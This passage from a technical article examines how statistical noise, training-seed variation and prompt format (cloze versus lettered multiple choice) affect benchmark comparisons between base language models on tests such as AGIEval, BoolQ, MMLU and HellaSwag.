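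Those models were well above chance, which is near 10% on MMLU-Pro. Models at chance should agree less often. If A and B guessed independently on AGIEval, exactly one of them would be right on 36% of the questions, and the paired formula would give 1.2 points, the same as the unpaired one.

Near chance, two models can also agree because they share an answer preference, and a paired test is then very sensitive to small differences in that preference. Suppose again that A and B ignore the BoolQ passages, and that B says "yes" wherever A does and on about 400 other questions. They differ only on those 400, and B gets about 250 of them right while A gets about 150. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of roughly one in a million, even though neither model uses the passages.

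### How small a gap a test can find

A measured gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, the measured gap would fall below the threshold half the time. For the measured gap to be significant 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.80 standard errors.

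The table gives it in points for several levels of agreement between the models. "Disagree" means that exactly one of them is right.

| Test | Gap between A and B | Independent answers | Disagree on 20% | Disagree on 10% | Disagree on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| BoolQ | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| MNLI matched | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
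| TruthfulQA MC1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

If the models answer independently, all four gaps are too small for the tests to detect reliably. AGIEval could not reliably detect a one-point gap even if the models disagreed on only 5% of the questions.

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of a given size. Detecting a true one-point difference on AGIEval, which has 2,546 questions, would take about 15,700 if the models disagree on 20% of them and about 28,500 if they answer independently. Some evaluators publish the smallest difference their own tests can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 items in its main test, calculates that it can resolve differences of 3.6 points among its top five fine-tuned systems at a stricter 1% level, but the largest gap between those systems is 2.8 points.

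Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference in scores. Its assumptions give 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. The example also assumes that each question's score is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Miller recommends scoring questions this way when the model answers without writing out its reasoning, because rounding each probability to right or wrong can add a lot of variance, tripling it in one of Miller's examples. For scores that count only right and wrong answers, detecting a three-point gap near AGIEval's chance level takes about 1,700 questions if one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of them, and 3,200 if the models' answers are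 independent.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined whether language tests have enough items to detect the improvements that papers claim. It collected accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that includes MNLI. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Only an estimated 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with an 80% chance of detecting a typical gain. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, the minimum detectable difference was 1.62 points, while the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points.

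The models in those papers had been trained on the tasks and scored around 90%. Card and colleagues estimated a minimum detectable difference of 0.67 points for MNLI's matched test set, which has 9,796 items. That is about a third of the 1.9 points for A and B on a set of nearly the same size. Strong models make few errors and mostly agree, so the same number of questions is enough to detect much smaller differences between them.

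Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose B's true lead on AGIEval is one point and the models answer independently. The measured gap would be significant only about 13% of the time. Because a gap must exceed 2.3 points to be significant, every significant lead for B would be more than twice the true lead, and about one significant result in fifty would favour the wrong model. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published gaps will be too large on average.

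### Questions that share a passage

The formulas above assume that the questions are independent. If ten questions concern one passage and a model misreads it, the model may get several of them wrong together, so the ten questions provide less information than ten on separate passages. Miller adjusts for this by adding a term to the squared standard error:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

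Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same passage, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such ordered pairs. For a gap between two models, the paired differences replace the scores in this calculation. In Miller's measurements, clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On RACE-H, where a passage has three or four questions, the factor was 1.10.

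Two LSAT parts and both versions of SAT English in AGIEval (Zhong et al.) contain groups of related questions. These parts have 911 of the 2,546 questions. The two versions of SAT English also share their questions, so they aren't independent. To account for correlated scores within groups, a rough formula from survey statistics multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. With six questions per group and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of the AGIEval gap would rise from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

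The effect is probably smaller still for A and B, because random guesses about the same passage are uncorrelated. Clustering matters more for models that can read the passages, and most when the questions are near copies of each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school maths problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when all of them came from ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

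Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised that figure to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. With 20 templates, it reached 93%. AGIEval's SAT English part has 206 questions, and SAT reading passages usually have about ten questions each, so an interval for that part alone would be based on about twenty passages.

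### Small tests and the normal approximation

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes an average of answers well only when there are many of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method can fail completely on the smallest tests, where a model that answers every question correctly gets an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the score.

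They decline to name a safe number of questions, though they consider the normal method adequate for thousands. TruthfulQA has 817, which is more than their largest simulation but fewer than thousands. Model A's score of 24.0% there has a normal interval of 21.1 to 26.9 and a Wilson interval of 21.2 to 27.0, so the choice of method hardly matters. On a 206-question part of AGIEval, the same score would have a normal interval of 18.2 to 29.8 and a Wilson interval of 18.7 to 30.3. The endpoints of the normal interval are off by half a point, but the interval is almost 12 points wide with either method, so the small number of questions is a much bigger problem than the formula. For models that answer independently, the minimum detectable difference on such a part is also about 12 points.

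Bowyer and colleagues also argue that evaluators should analyse each part of a test like AGIEval separately, because a test made of unlike parts is not one random sample. This makes sense for studying the parts themselves, but the standard error of the total remains usable if the mix of parts stays fixed. Qiu tested this on a set of 500 maths problems. The ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

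### Many tests at once

If A and B were equally accurate on all four tests, each gap would have a 5% chance of passing as significant, and the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value must fall below 0.0125. The BoolQ gap, at 0.014, narrowly misses this threshold, and the MNLI gap, at 0.027, clearly misses it. The Holm correction gives the same result because it loosens the threshold only after one gap has passed, and none does.

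The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant, which is a looser goal than limiting the chance of any false finding. It compares the smallest of four p-values with 0.0125, the next with 0.025, and so on. Neither gap passes here either, so without pairing, none of B's four leads is significant after correction. B's lead on every test adds little evidence, since one of two equally good models would lead on all four in one case out of eight.

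Comparing more models requires more tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Of the 15 pairs among the six real models on MMLU-Pro, five differed significantly before correction and three after it.

Pretraining papers often report many more comparisons, for example several variants of a method on eight tests each. With 60 comparisons and no real differences, three would be expected to pass at the 5% level (*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 2026). A reader who sees only the winning variant cannot make the correction, because it depends on how many variants the team tried. Corrections also account only for chance, so the one-in-a-million result for two blind models on BoolQ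 would remain significant after any of them.

### These questions, or all questions of the kind

Likelihood scoring involves no random sampling, so B certainly gets about 25 more of AGIEval's 2,546 questions right than A. The uncertainty is about how the two models would do on other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its accuracy across all questions like them. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

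Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions themselves matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. A team choosing between two pretraining recipes doesn't care about 2,546 particular exam questions, so it needs generalized accuracy and the standard errors in this section.

The pool of questions behind those errors is hypothetical, however. AGIEval did not draw its questions at random from a list of all exam questions, and TruthfulQA uses questions written for the benchmark. The interval therefore applies only to new questions collected or written in the same way. A new BoolQ sample of the same kind would again have "yes" as the answer to about 62% of its questions, so a blind B that says "yes" more often than a blind A would again score higher. On a set with equally many "yes" and "no" answers, both would have an expected score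 of 50%.

The intervals also treat A and B as fixed networks, so they don't include how much a score would change if the team trained the model again with the same recipe. Madaan and colleagues measure that variation separately.

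## Differences between training runs of the same recipe

Training a language model involves random choices. The training program sets the network's initial parameters to random numbers and usually shuffles the training text. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. The random-number generator behind these choices starts from a number called the seed, so repeating a recipe with a new seed produces a different network.

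Two such networks learn much the same things from the same text, but small differences between them can decide how each answers a question when neither really knows the answer. After the BoolQ question about the ice-hockey team, one run might give "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.24, while a second run gives 0.26 and 0.27 (invented numbers again). The correct answer is "no", so only the second run is scored as correct.

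The intervals in the previous section treat each network as fixed, so they leave this variation out. Suppose each run has its own accuracy on the whole pool of questions, and these accuracies vary between runs with a standard deviation τ. Across new runs and new questions, the variance of a score is then about

variance of a score = τ² + p(1 − p)/n

Those intervals include only the second term. Ten times as many questions would cut that term to a tenth but leave τ unchanged. Anyone choosing between two recipes needs both terms, because the next model will come from a new run.

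### Ten runs of one 7B recipe

Madaan and colleagues measured how much scores vary between training runs of models the size of A and B. Their ten models share the Llama 2 7B design, data mixture, training settings and text order, and differ only in the seed for the starting parameters. Each run took 50,000 steps, or about two and a half days on 256 A100 chips. They saved 21 checkpoints per run, one for every 10 billion tokens, and tested all 210.

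Every run used the same data order, so the results don't include any variation that shuffling adds. If the data order changed too, the scores would probably vary at least as much.

The table shows their results for AGIEval, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each of HellaSwag's 10,042 items asks for the most plausible of four endings to a short description.

| Test | Solved examples in the prompt | Mean accuracy (%) | Seed standard deviation (points) | 95% interval (± points) | Monotonicity |
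|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 3 to 5 | 23.44 | 0.77 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice format | 5 | 25.86 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| HellaSwag | 0 | 70.08 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The mean is over the ten final checkpoints. For the seed standard deviation, Madaan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at each of the 21 points in training, then averaged the results. The interval is the usual one over questions, averaged over all 210 checkpoints.

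Monotonicity is the rank correlation between a run's 21 scores and their order in time, and it equals 1 if every checkpoint beats the one before. If no scores tie, the monotonicity values imply that a later checkpoint beats an earlier one 99.5% of the time on HellaSwag, about 68% on AGIEval and about 55% on MMLU, compared with 50% by chance. The models were perhaps improving slightly on AGIEval, but their MMLU scores barely reflect 210 billion tokens of training.

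Only the HellaSwag scores are zero-shot. The AGIEval and MMLU prompts contained solved examples, but the models still scored near chance, so the results are a reasonable but inexact guide to A and B on AGIEval. The study's 13 tests did not include BoolQ, MNLI or TruthfulQA.

Madaan and colleagues observe that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval, and suggest that researchers who know it can make finer distinctions between data mixtures. But the two columns aren't on the same scale, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, while the seed column gives one standard deviation. Dividing the interval by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.83 points for AGIEval, 0.37 for MMLU and 0.47 for HellaSwag. Seed variation is less than half the standard error from question sampling on HellaSwag, about equal to it on AGIEval and 1.5 times as large on MMLU. Knowing the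 seed variation therefore allows finer distinctions on HellaSwag, where the models do well, but not on AGIEval or MMLU, where they score near chance.

### Runs compared with independent guessers

A benchmark for these numbers is the variation that pure guessing would produce. If each run answered every question independently of the other runs, always with the same probability p of being right, its score would vary by the question-sampling error alone, √(p(1 − p)/n). The table below applies this formula to the average accuracy of the ten final checkpoints and compares it with the variation that Madaan and colleagues report for those checkpoints. The calculation uses their figures but does not appear in their paper. (The observed values differ a little from those above because they come from the end of training only.)

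| Test | Mean accuracy (%) | Observed standard deviation | If runs answered independently | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval English | 23.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice format | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.6 |
| SIQA | 46.7 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| COPA | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 | 0.5 |

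ARC-Challenge consists of hard school science questions, and the other three new tests cover everyday reasoning. The ratio is 0.6 or less on all five tests where the models score clearly above chance, and above 1 on the two tests where they score near chance.

The difference comes from how consistently the runs get the same questions right or wrong. Only questions that some runs get right and others get wrong add to the variation between runs. On HellaSwag, the observed variation of 0.12 points is what we would expect if about 6% of the questions were coin tosses and every run had the same result on the rest. On AGIEval, the scores of the ten models vary as if almost every answer were an independent random draw.

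Ratios above 1 need another explanation, because independent guessing already assumes no agreement between runs. One possible explanation is that runs prefer different answer letters. Such a preference would change many answers together, which would shift the score if some letters are correct more often than others. Madaan and colleagues do not report which letters their models chose, so this remains a guess.

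The excess is uncertain because a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true value lies between 0.69 and 1.83 times the observed one with 95% confidence. That gives 0.64 to 1.70 points for AGIEval and 0.34 to 0.89 for MMLU, and both ranges include the value for independent guessing. For HellaSwag the range is 0.08 to 0.22, far below the 0.46 for independent guessing. The runs therefore clearly agree on HellaSwag, while the results on the other two benchmarks are consistent with independent guessing. For MMLU, the average over all 21 checkpoints (0.57) is stronger evidence of some extra variation, although neighbouring checkpoints of a run are related, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate measurements would.

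The ten runs' mean score on AGIEval is 0.9 points above the 22.5% expected from random guessing, with a standard error of about 0.3 points, a difference that a single run could not reveal. The recipe therefore seems to produce models that score very slightly above chance, unless the ten models share a preference for answer letters that happen to be correct more often.

The scores of models A and B are both typical of this group of ten. A's 23.4% equals the group average, and B's 24.4% is one standard deviation above it. About one in seven runs of the same recipe would score at least as high as B, and the best of ten would typically score about 24.9%.

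### Probability scores and shorter tests

Madaan and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the noise. One was to replace accuracy with a continuous score, the share of probability that the model gives to an answer. They hoped that a small shift in probability would change the score even when it didn't change which option ranked highest.

They measure the benefit with a signal-to-noise ratio, the mean score over the ten runs divided by the standard deviation. On AGIEval the ratio is 25 for accuracy and 255 for the probability score, and on MMLU it is 52 and 348. The probability score has the higher ratio on every test, and they conclude that it may be the better basis for comparing models.

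That definition counts the chance level as signal. A model that knows nothing still gets a mean of 22.5% on AGIEval, and a probability score that barely moved between any two models, good or bad, would have a superb ratio. Measuring the mean from the chance level instead makes most of the advantage vanish. On AGIEval, accuracy is then 1.0 standard deviations above chance and the probability score a little under 2. On MMLU the order reverses, with 1.7 for accuracy and 1.5 for the probability score. HellaSwag and PIQA also come out better with accuracy, while ARC-Challenge, SIQA and COPA come out better with probabilities. (The AGIEval figures are sensitive to the exact chance level, since both scores are so close to it.)

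The monotonicity figures are also mixed. During training, the probability score rose less steadily than accuracy on AGIEval (0.29 against 0.37) but slightly more steadily on MMLU (0.15 against 0.09). A better test of either score would be to train a second recipe ten times and see which score separates the two recipes' runs more clearly.

The paper is also somewhat unclear about which probability it uses. Its main description refers to the probability of the predicted answer, but one figure refers to that of the correct answer. Only the second depends on which answer is right. The reported MMLU mean of 0.2511 fits the correct answer better, because the highest of four probabilities would normally average well above 0.25.

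Madaan and colleagues also tried item analysis, a method from exam design that measures how well each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Exam designers drop the questions that do this badly. With 70 base models as test-takers, the researchers calculated each question's discrimination, the correlation between getting that question right and doing well overall. Discrimination values from the weaker models were poor predictors of those from the 14 strongest. The correlation between the two sets was 0.29 on ARC-Challenge and −0.30 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Dropping the least discriminating questions, up to a fifth of the total, improved precision modestly but shifted the average score, so the researchers advise against it.

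A published method based on item response theory did no better. It fits an item response model to many language models' answers, groups similar questions, and picks 100 representative ones from each test. One version weights the 100 results, and a second also uses the fitted model to estimate the full score.

| Test | Seed standard deviation, full test | 100 questions, weighted | 100 questions, with the fitted model |
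|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

On HellaSwag, the variation between seeds grew about tenfold. Monotonicity also fell, from 0.99 to 0.84 and 0.80. When the 70 models were ranked, up to 12% of pairs came out in the opposite order from the full test. Among the 14 strongest models, the figure reached 31% for one version on HellaSwag. The paper concludes that the method is a fair way to estimate one model's average score with little compute, but a poor way to compare models during pretraining.

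Most of that loss comes from using fewer questions. Cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 questions to a random 100 should multiply independent noise by about ten, from 0.21 to 2.1 points, and the selected questions also produced 2.1. On ARC-Challenge, they produced less noise than the same calculation predicts (1.80 against 2.73). The selected questions were therefore no noisier than a random hundred, and the negative result mainly reflects the small number of questions. The item response model in the experiment also has no guessing floor, so the experiment can't show whether modelling the floor would help with scores near chance.

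### How many runs a one-point gap needs

With a seed standard deviation of 0.77 points on AGIEval, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.77, or about 1.1 points. Using the seed standard deviation of 0.93 from the final checkpoints raises this to 1.3 points. Two runs of the same recipe would therefore score at least a point apart between 36% and 45% of the time, so Model B's one-point lead over A is within the ordinary variation between such runs.

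Training each recipe several times and comparing the averages shrinks the noise. If the seed standard deviation is σ and the true gap between the recipes is Δ, finding the gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes

runs per recipe = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

Detecting a one-point gap takes about ten runs of each recipe (9.3 before rounding) if σ = 0.77, and 14 if σ = 0.93. Because σ is uncertain, the requirement could be anywhere from 7 to about 45 runs of each recipe.

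The calculation in the previous section gives nearly the same result. For two models that answer independently, detecting a one-point gap on AGIEval took about 28,500 questions, and eleven runs answering 2,546 questions each supply about 28,000 answers. When a recipe's runs guess independently, another run is as useful as another set of questions. Adding the seed variation near chance to the full question-sampling error would therefore count much of the same randomness twice.

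Finding a one-point gap on one test with ten runs of each recipe, at the scale Madaan and colleagues used, would take about 306,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of each could find a gap of about 1.8 points if the team already knows σ. On HellaSwag, σ is 0.21, so one run of each recipe is enough to find a one-point gap, provided the team has learned from earlier runs that σ is that small.

Score fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run are also a sign of noise, and measuring them takes less compute than repeating the run. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) found these fluctuations large enough that the curves of competing training strategies kept crossing.

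### Small gains that held up over three seeds

Two studies from 2026 repeated their main comparisons with three seeds, and the gain remained in both. They are the best evidence that some gaps of a point or two should not be dismissed.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, studied how the choice of training documents affects zero-shot scores. Their filter keeps the web documents that bring the training text's word frequencies closest to those of seven chosen tests. They compared it with random selection and an earlier selection method, using two collections of web text (DCLM and FineWeb-Edu) and models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. They trained 36 models from scratch on 70 billion tokens each, using three seeds for each of the twelve combinations. The seed changed the starting parameters, the dropout and the order of the data.

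The filtered text beat the random selection by 1.8 to 3.6 points on average across the seven tests, and it came first for every seed in every combination. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.56 points. With noise that small, three runs are enough to detect gains of this size, and Kim and colleagues' significance tests support this.

In the second study, *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) warmed up a network with 500 training steps on artificial sequences of interleaved brackets before pretraining it on ordinary text. For one 3-billion-parameter recipe, they ran three seeds with the warm-up and three without. The seeds differed in both starting parameters and data order. After 21 billion tokens of text, the warm-up raised the average over ten tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

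Both studies used smaller models than A and B, but the difference in tests matters more. The seven tests in the first study contain nearly 37,000 questions, and the smaller models scored around 90% on one of them and 75% or more on another. The second study averages scores over ten tests and over six checkpoints per run, which removes some of the noise. Runs score similarly under these conditions. The filter in the first study also had access to the vocabulary of the tests that measured its gain, so Kim and colleagues describe that gain as an upper bound.

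In the second study, the effect of the warm-up was less steady on individual tests. HellaSwag scores rose by 3.6, 3.4 and 2.7 points. On RACE, a four-option reading exam where the models scored only about 33%, the changes were −0.6, −0.4 and +0.6 points. The effect also changed sign on a test of grammatical judgement (−0.3, +0.1 and +0.9), where the models without the warm-up differed among themselves by 1.6 points.

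The study also compares 7B models, but with only one run of each kind. The warm-up's lead on the ten-test average was 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 points at four stages of training up to 75.5 billion tokens. These are four measurements of the same two networks, so they are not independent. At 3 billion parameters, the average score without the warm-up varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 0.35 points. The first three leads at 7B are about that size. Given the 3B results, the lead may well be real, but the 7B runs alone could not establish it.

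### Seeds that change the answer preference

The first study also tested its 1.34-billion-parameter models on BoolQ, which was not one of the seven tests the filter targeted. The table compares their average BoolQ and HellaSwag scores over three seeds, with standard deviations.

| Training text | HellaSwag (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM, random selection | 60.6 ± 0.5 | 62.0 ± 1.0 |
| DCLM, filtered | 66.8 ± 0.1 | 57.8 ± 2.5 |
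| FineWeb-Edu, random selection | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 3.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu, filtered | 64.1 ± 0.4 | 60.8 ± 1.6 |

These scores come from the same networks on two tests, and BoolQ varies far more between seeds than the other test does. Kim and colleagues report eight such groups at this size, counting the two other selection methods. In all eight, the average BoolQ score is below the 62.2% that a constant answer would get. Pooled across the eight groups, the standard deviation between seeds is 2.4 points.

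Question sampling would account for only about 0.85 points of that. The rest is variation in the runs themselves, the τ of the formula above, which a longer BoolQ would not reduce. The cause is probably differences in answer preferences. By the earlier formula for a blind model, a spread of 2.4 points needs the runs to differ by only about ten percentage points in how often they answer "yes". Confirming this would require the predicted labels.

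If A and B vary as much between training runs as these smaller models, the difference in BoolQ score between two runs of one recipe would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and 38% of such pairs would differ by three points or more. The test over questions gave B's lead a p-value of 0.014, so B is likely to beat A on further BoolQ questions. But a second training run of B's recipe might well lose to a second run of A's.

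Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned pretrained mixture-of-experts models to reason in Greek. For weeks they interpreted score differences of a few points between models trained on different versions of their data. Then they repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. The range of 7.7 points is larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and the standard deviation is 4.4 points. They would have needed about 11 runs per version to detect their largest measured effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

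On 41% of the questions, the low run omitted the answer line that the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. Its average recall on the logic questions, which have the labels "true", "false" and "unknown", was 35.6%, barely above the 33.3% a model would get without using the question. The other two runs reached 56.2% and 54.0%. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models, changing the seed cut recall for "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not change recall for the other two labels. They attribute this to a shift in the model's preference from "true" to "unknown" and explicitly not to a loss of ability.

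Their setting differs considerably from 7B pretraining. They trained small matrices added to a finished model, for one pass over about 59,000 examples in batches of 32, whereas Madaan and colleagues trained a whole network for 50,000 steps on batches of about four million tokens. Small batches make each step noisier. Their models also wrote out long answers that could end in the wrong format, which cannot happen under likelihood scoring. Three runs, one of them an outlier, give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 4.4 points should not be applied to A and B. The shift between labels could carry over, because base models have answer preferences too.

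## How the prompt format changes scores and rankings

The way an evaluator writes a question can change a score by far more than the gaps between A and B. Falcon 7B, a base model from 2023, scored 25% on ARC-Easy when it had to answer with a letter, about what guessing would give. It scored 81% on the same questions when the evaluator compared the answer texts. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, reports both figures. A change in format often moves two models' scores by different amounts, which can distort the comparison between them.

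### One question in three formats

One ARC-Easy question asks what Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. An evaluator can present it to a base model in three ways.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the program scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | the question, then "Answer:" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
| Multiple-choice | the question, the four options with the letters A to D, then "Answer:" | "A", "B", "C", "D" |
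| Hybrid | the question, the four options without letters, then "Answer:" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |

In the cloze format, the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the three wrong ones, which is close to what it was pretrained to do. But the prompt doesn't list the alternatives, so the format can't handle an option such as "none of the above" and works poorly for questions that ask for the best of several statements. Longer answers also get lower probabilities, so evaluators usually adjust for length.

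The multiple-choice format requires more of the model, which has to work out that the answer is iron, find iron in the list, and give the letter next to it. Researchers call this last skill symbol binding. The hybrid format lets the model compare the options but doesn't require a letter. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, leave the letters out of the hybrid prompt, as in the table. Alzahrani and colleagues keep the letters but still score the answer texts.

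### Knowing an answer and still scoring at chance

Madaan and colleagues tested their ten 7B models on MMLU in two formats, both with solved examples in the prompt. The models averaged 25.9% in the multiple-choice format, where chance is 25%, and 37.5% in the cloze format. The models and questions were the same, so the multiple-choice format failed to measure some of the models' knowledge.

The cloze scores were also much steadier. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over training, fell from 0.57 points in the multiple-choice format to 0.22, and monotonicity rose from 0.09 to 0.95. At the final checkpoints, the ten cloze scores varied by 0.12 points, about 0.3 times the variation expected from independent guessers. By the formula used earlier for AGIEval, detecting a one-point gap between two recipes would take about five runs of each in the multiple-choice format and one run of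 each in the cloze format.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that separates symbol binding from knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with letters. When the prompt had no letters, every model tested named the right color every time, so any mistake on the lettered version comes from the format. The right answer appears at each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always picks the same letter scores 25%.

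Across saved checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on the test rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, though some of the checkpoints that passed still did poorly on harder tests. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps the model ranked the letters correctly, but the margins were small and widened only with much more training. Presumably a small change of prompt can flip many answers in that period.

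Particular parts of the network also handle the letter step. Wiegreffe and colleagues swapped internal activations between prompts in the tuned version of the same model, which has 32 layers. They found that the choice of letter is settled at about layer 24, mainly by one attention head (a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones). When they labeled the options Q, Z, R and X, the network first favored A to D and switched to the right labels only at layer 29.

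Other models learned the multiple-choice format at different points in training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424, an earlier model in the same series, began to score above chance on multiple-choice MMLU after about 400 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues stopped training their 7B models at 210 billion tokens but trained a 13B model for longer. Its multiple-choice score jumped suddenly at about 800 billion tokens and was then higher than its cloze score.

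Gu and colleagues scored 15 base models both ways, with five solved examples. These are the results for seven models of about 7 billion parameters, in percent.

| Model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, cloze | BoolQ, letters | BoolQ, cloze | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 27.0 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 78.7 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
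| MPT 7B | 27.5 | 78.0 | 44.6 | 82.4 | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 57.5 | 86.1 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.8 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 64.0 | 50.3 |

A model's size doesn't determine whether it has learned the format. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 69.6% on ARC-Easy when answering by letter, far ahead of the first four models in the table.

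On MMLU, OLMo-7B-0424 leads the earlier OLMo 7B by 26 points by letter but by only 2 points in cloze format. The Allen Institute announced the new version as a 24-point improvement. Most of that jump seems to come from the model learning to answer with letters rather than learning new facts. A team that had changed its data between the two versions and looked only at the letter scores would have badly overestimated how much more the new model knew. The newer version is still a real improvement for anyone who wants a model that can take such tests. Cloze scores also have a ceiling, since even Llama 3 70B gets only 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in cloze format, compared with 93.7% by letter.

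### Scoring both formats and keeping the better one

OLMES deals with this by scoring every model in both formats and keeping the higher result. It also specifies the prompt wording, the five solved examples and the length adjustment for each test. The Allen Institute used the rule again for its next models, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.

OLMES tests each model in both the cloze and letter formats and reports the higher score. This keeps weak models from being judged on a format they haven't learned, and it makes scores from different laboratories comparable. It is less reliable for close comparisons, because two models' scores can come from different formats. On MMLU, Falcon's OLMES score is 42.1, from the cloze format, and Llama 2 7B's is 46.2, from the letter format. The gap of 4.1 points differs from the gap in either format alone, which is 2.3 points for cloze and 18.2 for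 letters.

Taking the higher of two noisy scores also inflates a model's score. If a model is equally good in both formats and the errors are independent, the higher score will be about 0.56 standard errors too high on average, or half a point on AGIEval. This inflation cancels in a comparison if both models' scores are inflated equally, but a model that is near chance in one format and well above it in the other gets almost no inflation.

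OLMES caps the larger tests at 1,000 questions (MMLU is an exception), and Gu and colleagues argue that prompt formatting would usually affect scores more than the lost precision does. That is reasonable for the absolute score of one model. When two models are compared, any formatting effect they share cancels, but the sampling error remains. Cutting BoolQ from 3,270 questions to 1,000 raises the minimum detectable difference from 3.4 points to about 6 for two models that answer independently.

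### Comparing 1,488 setups

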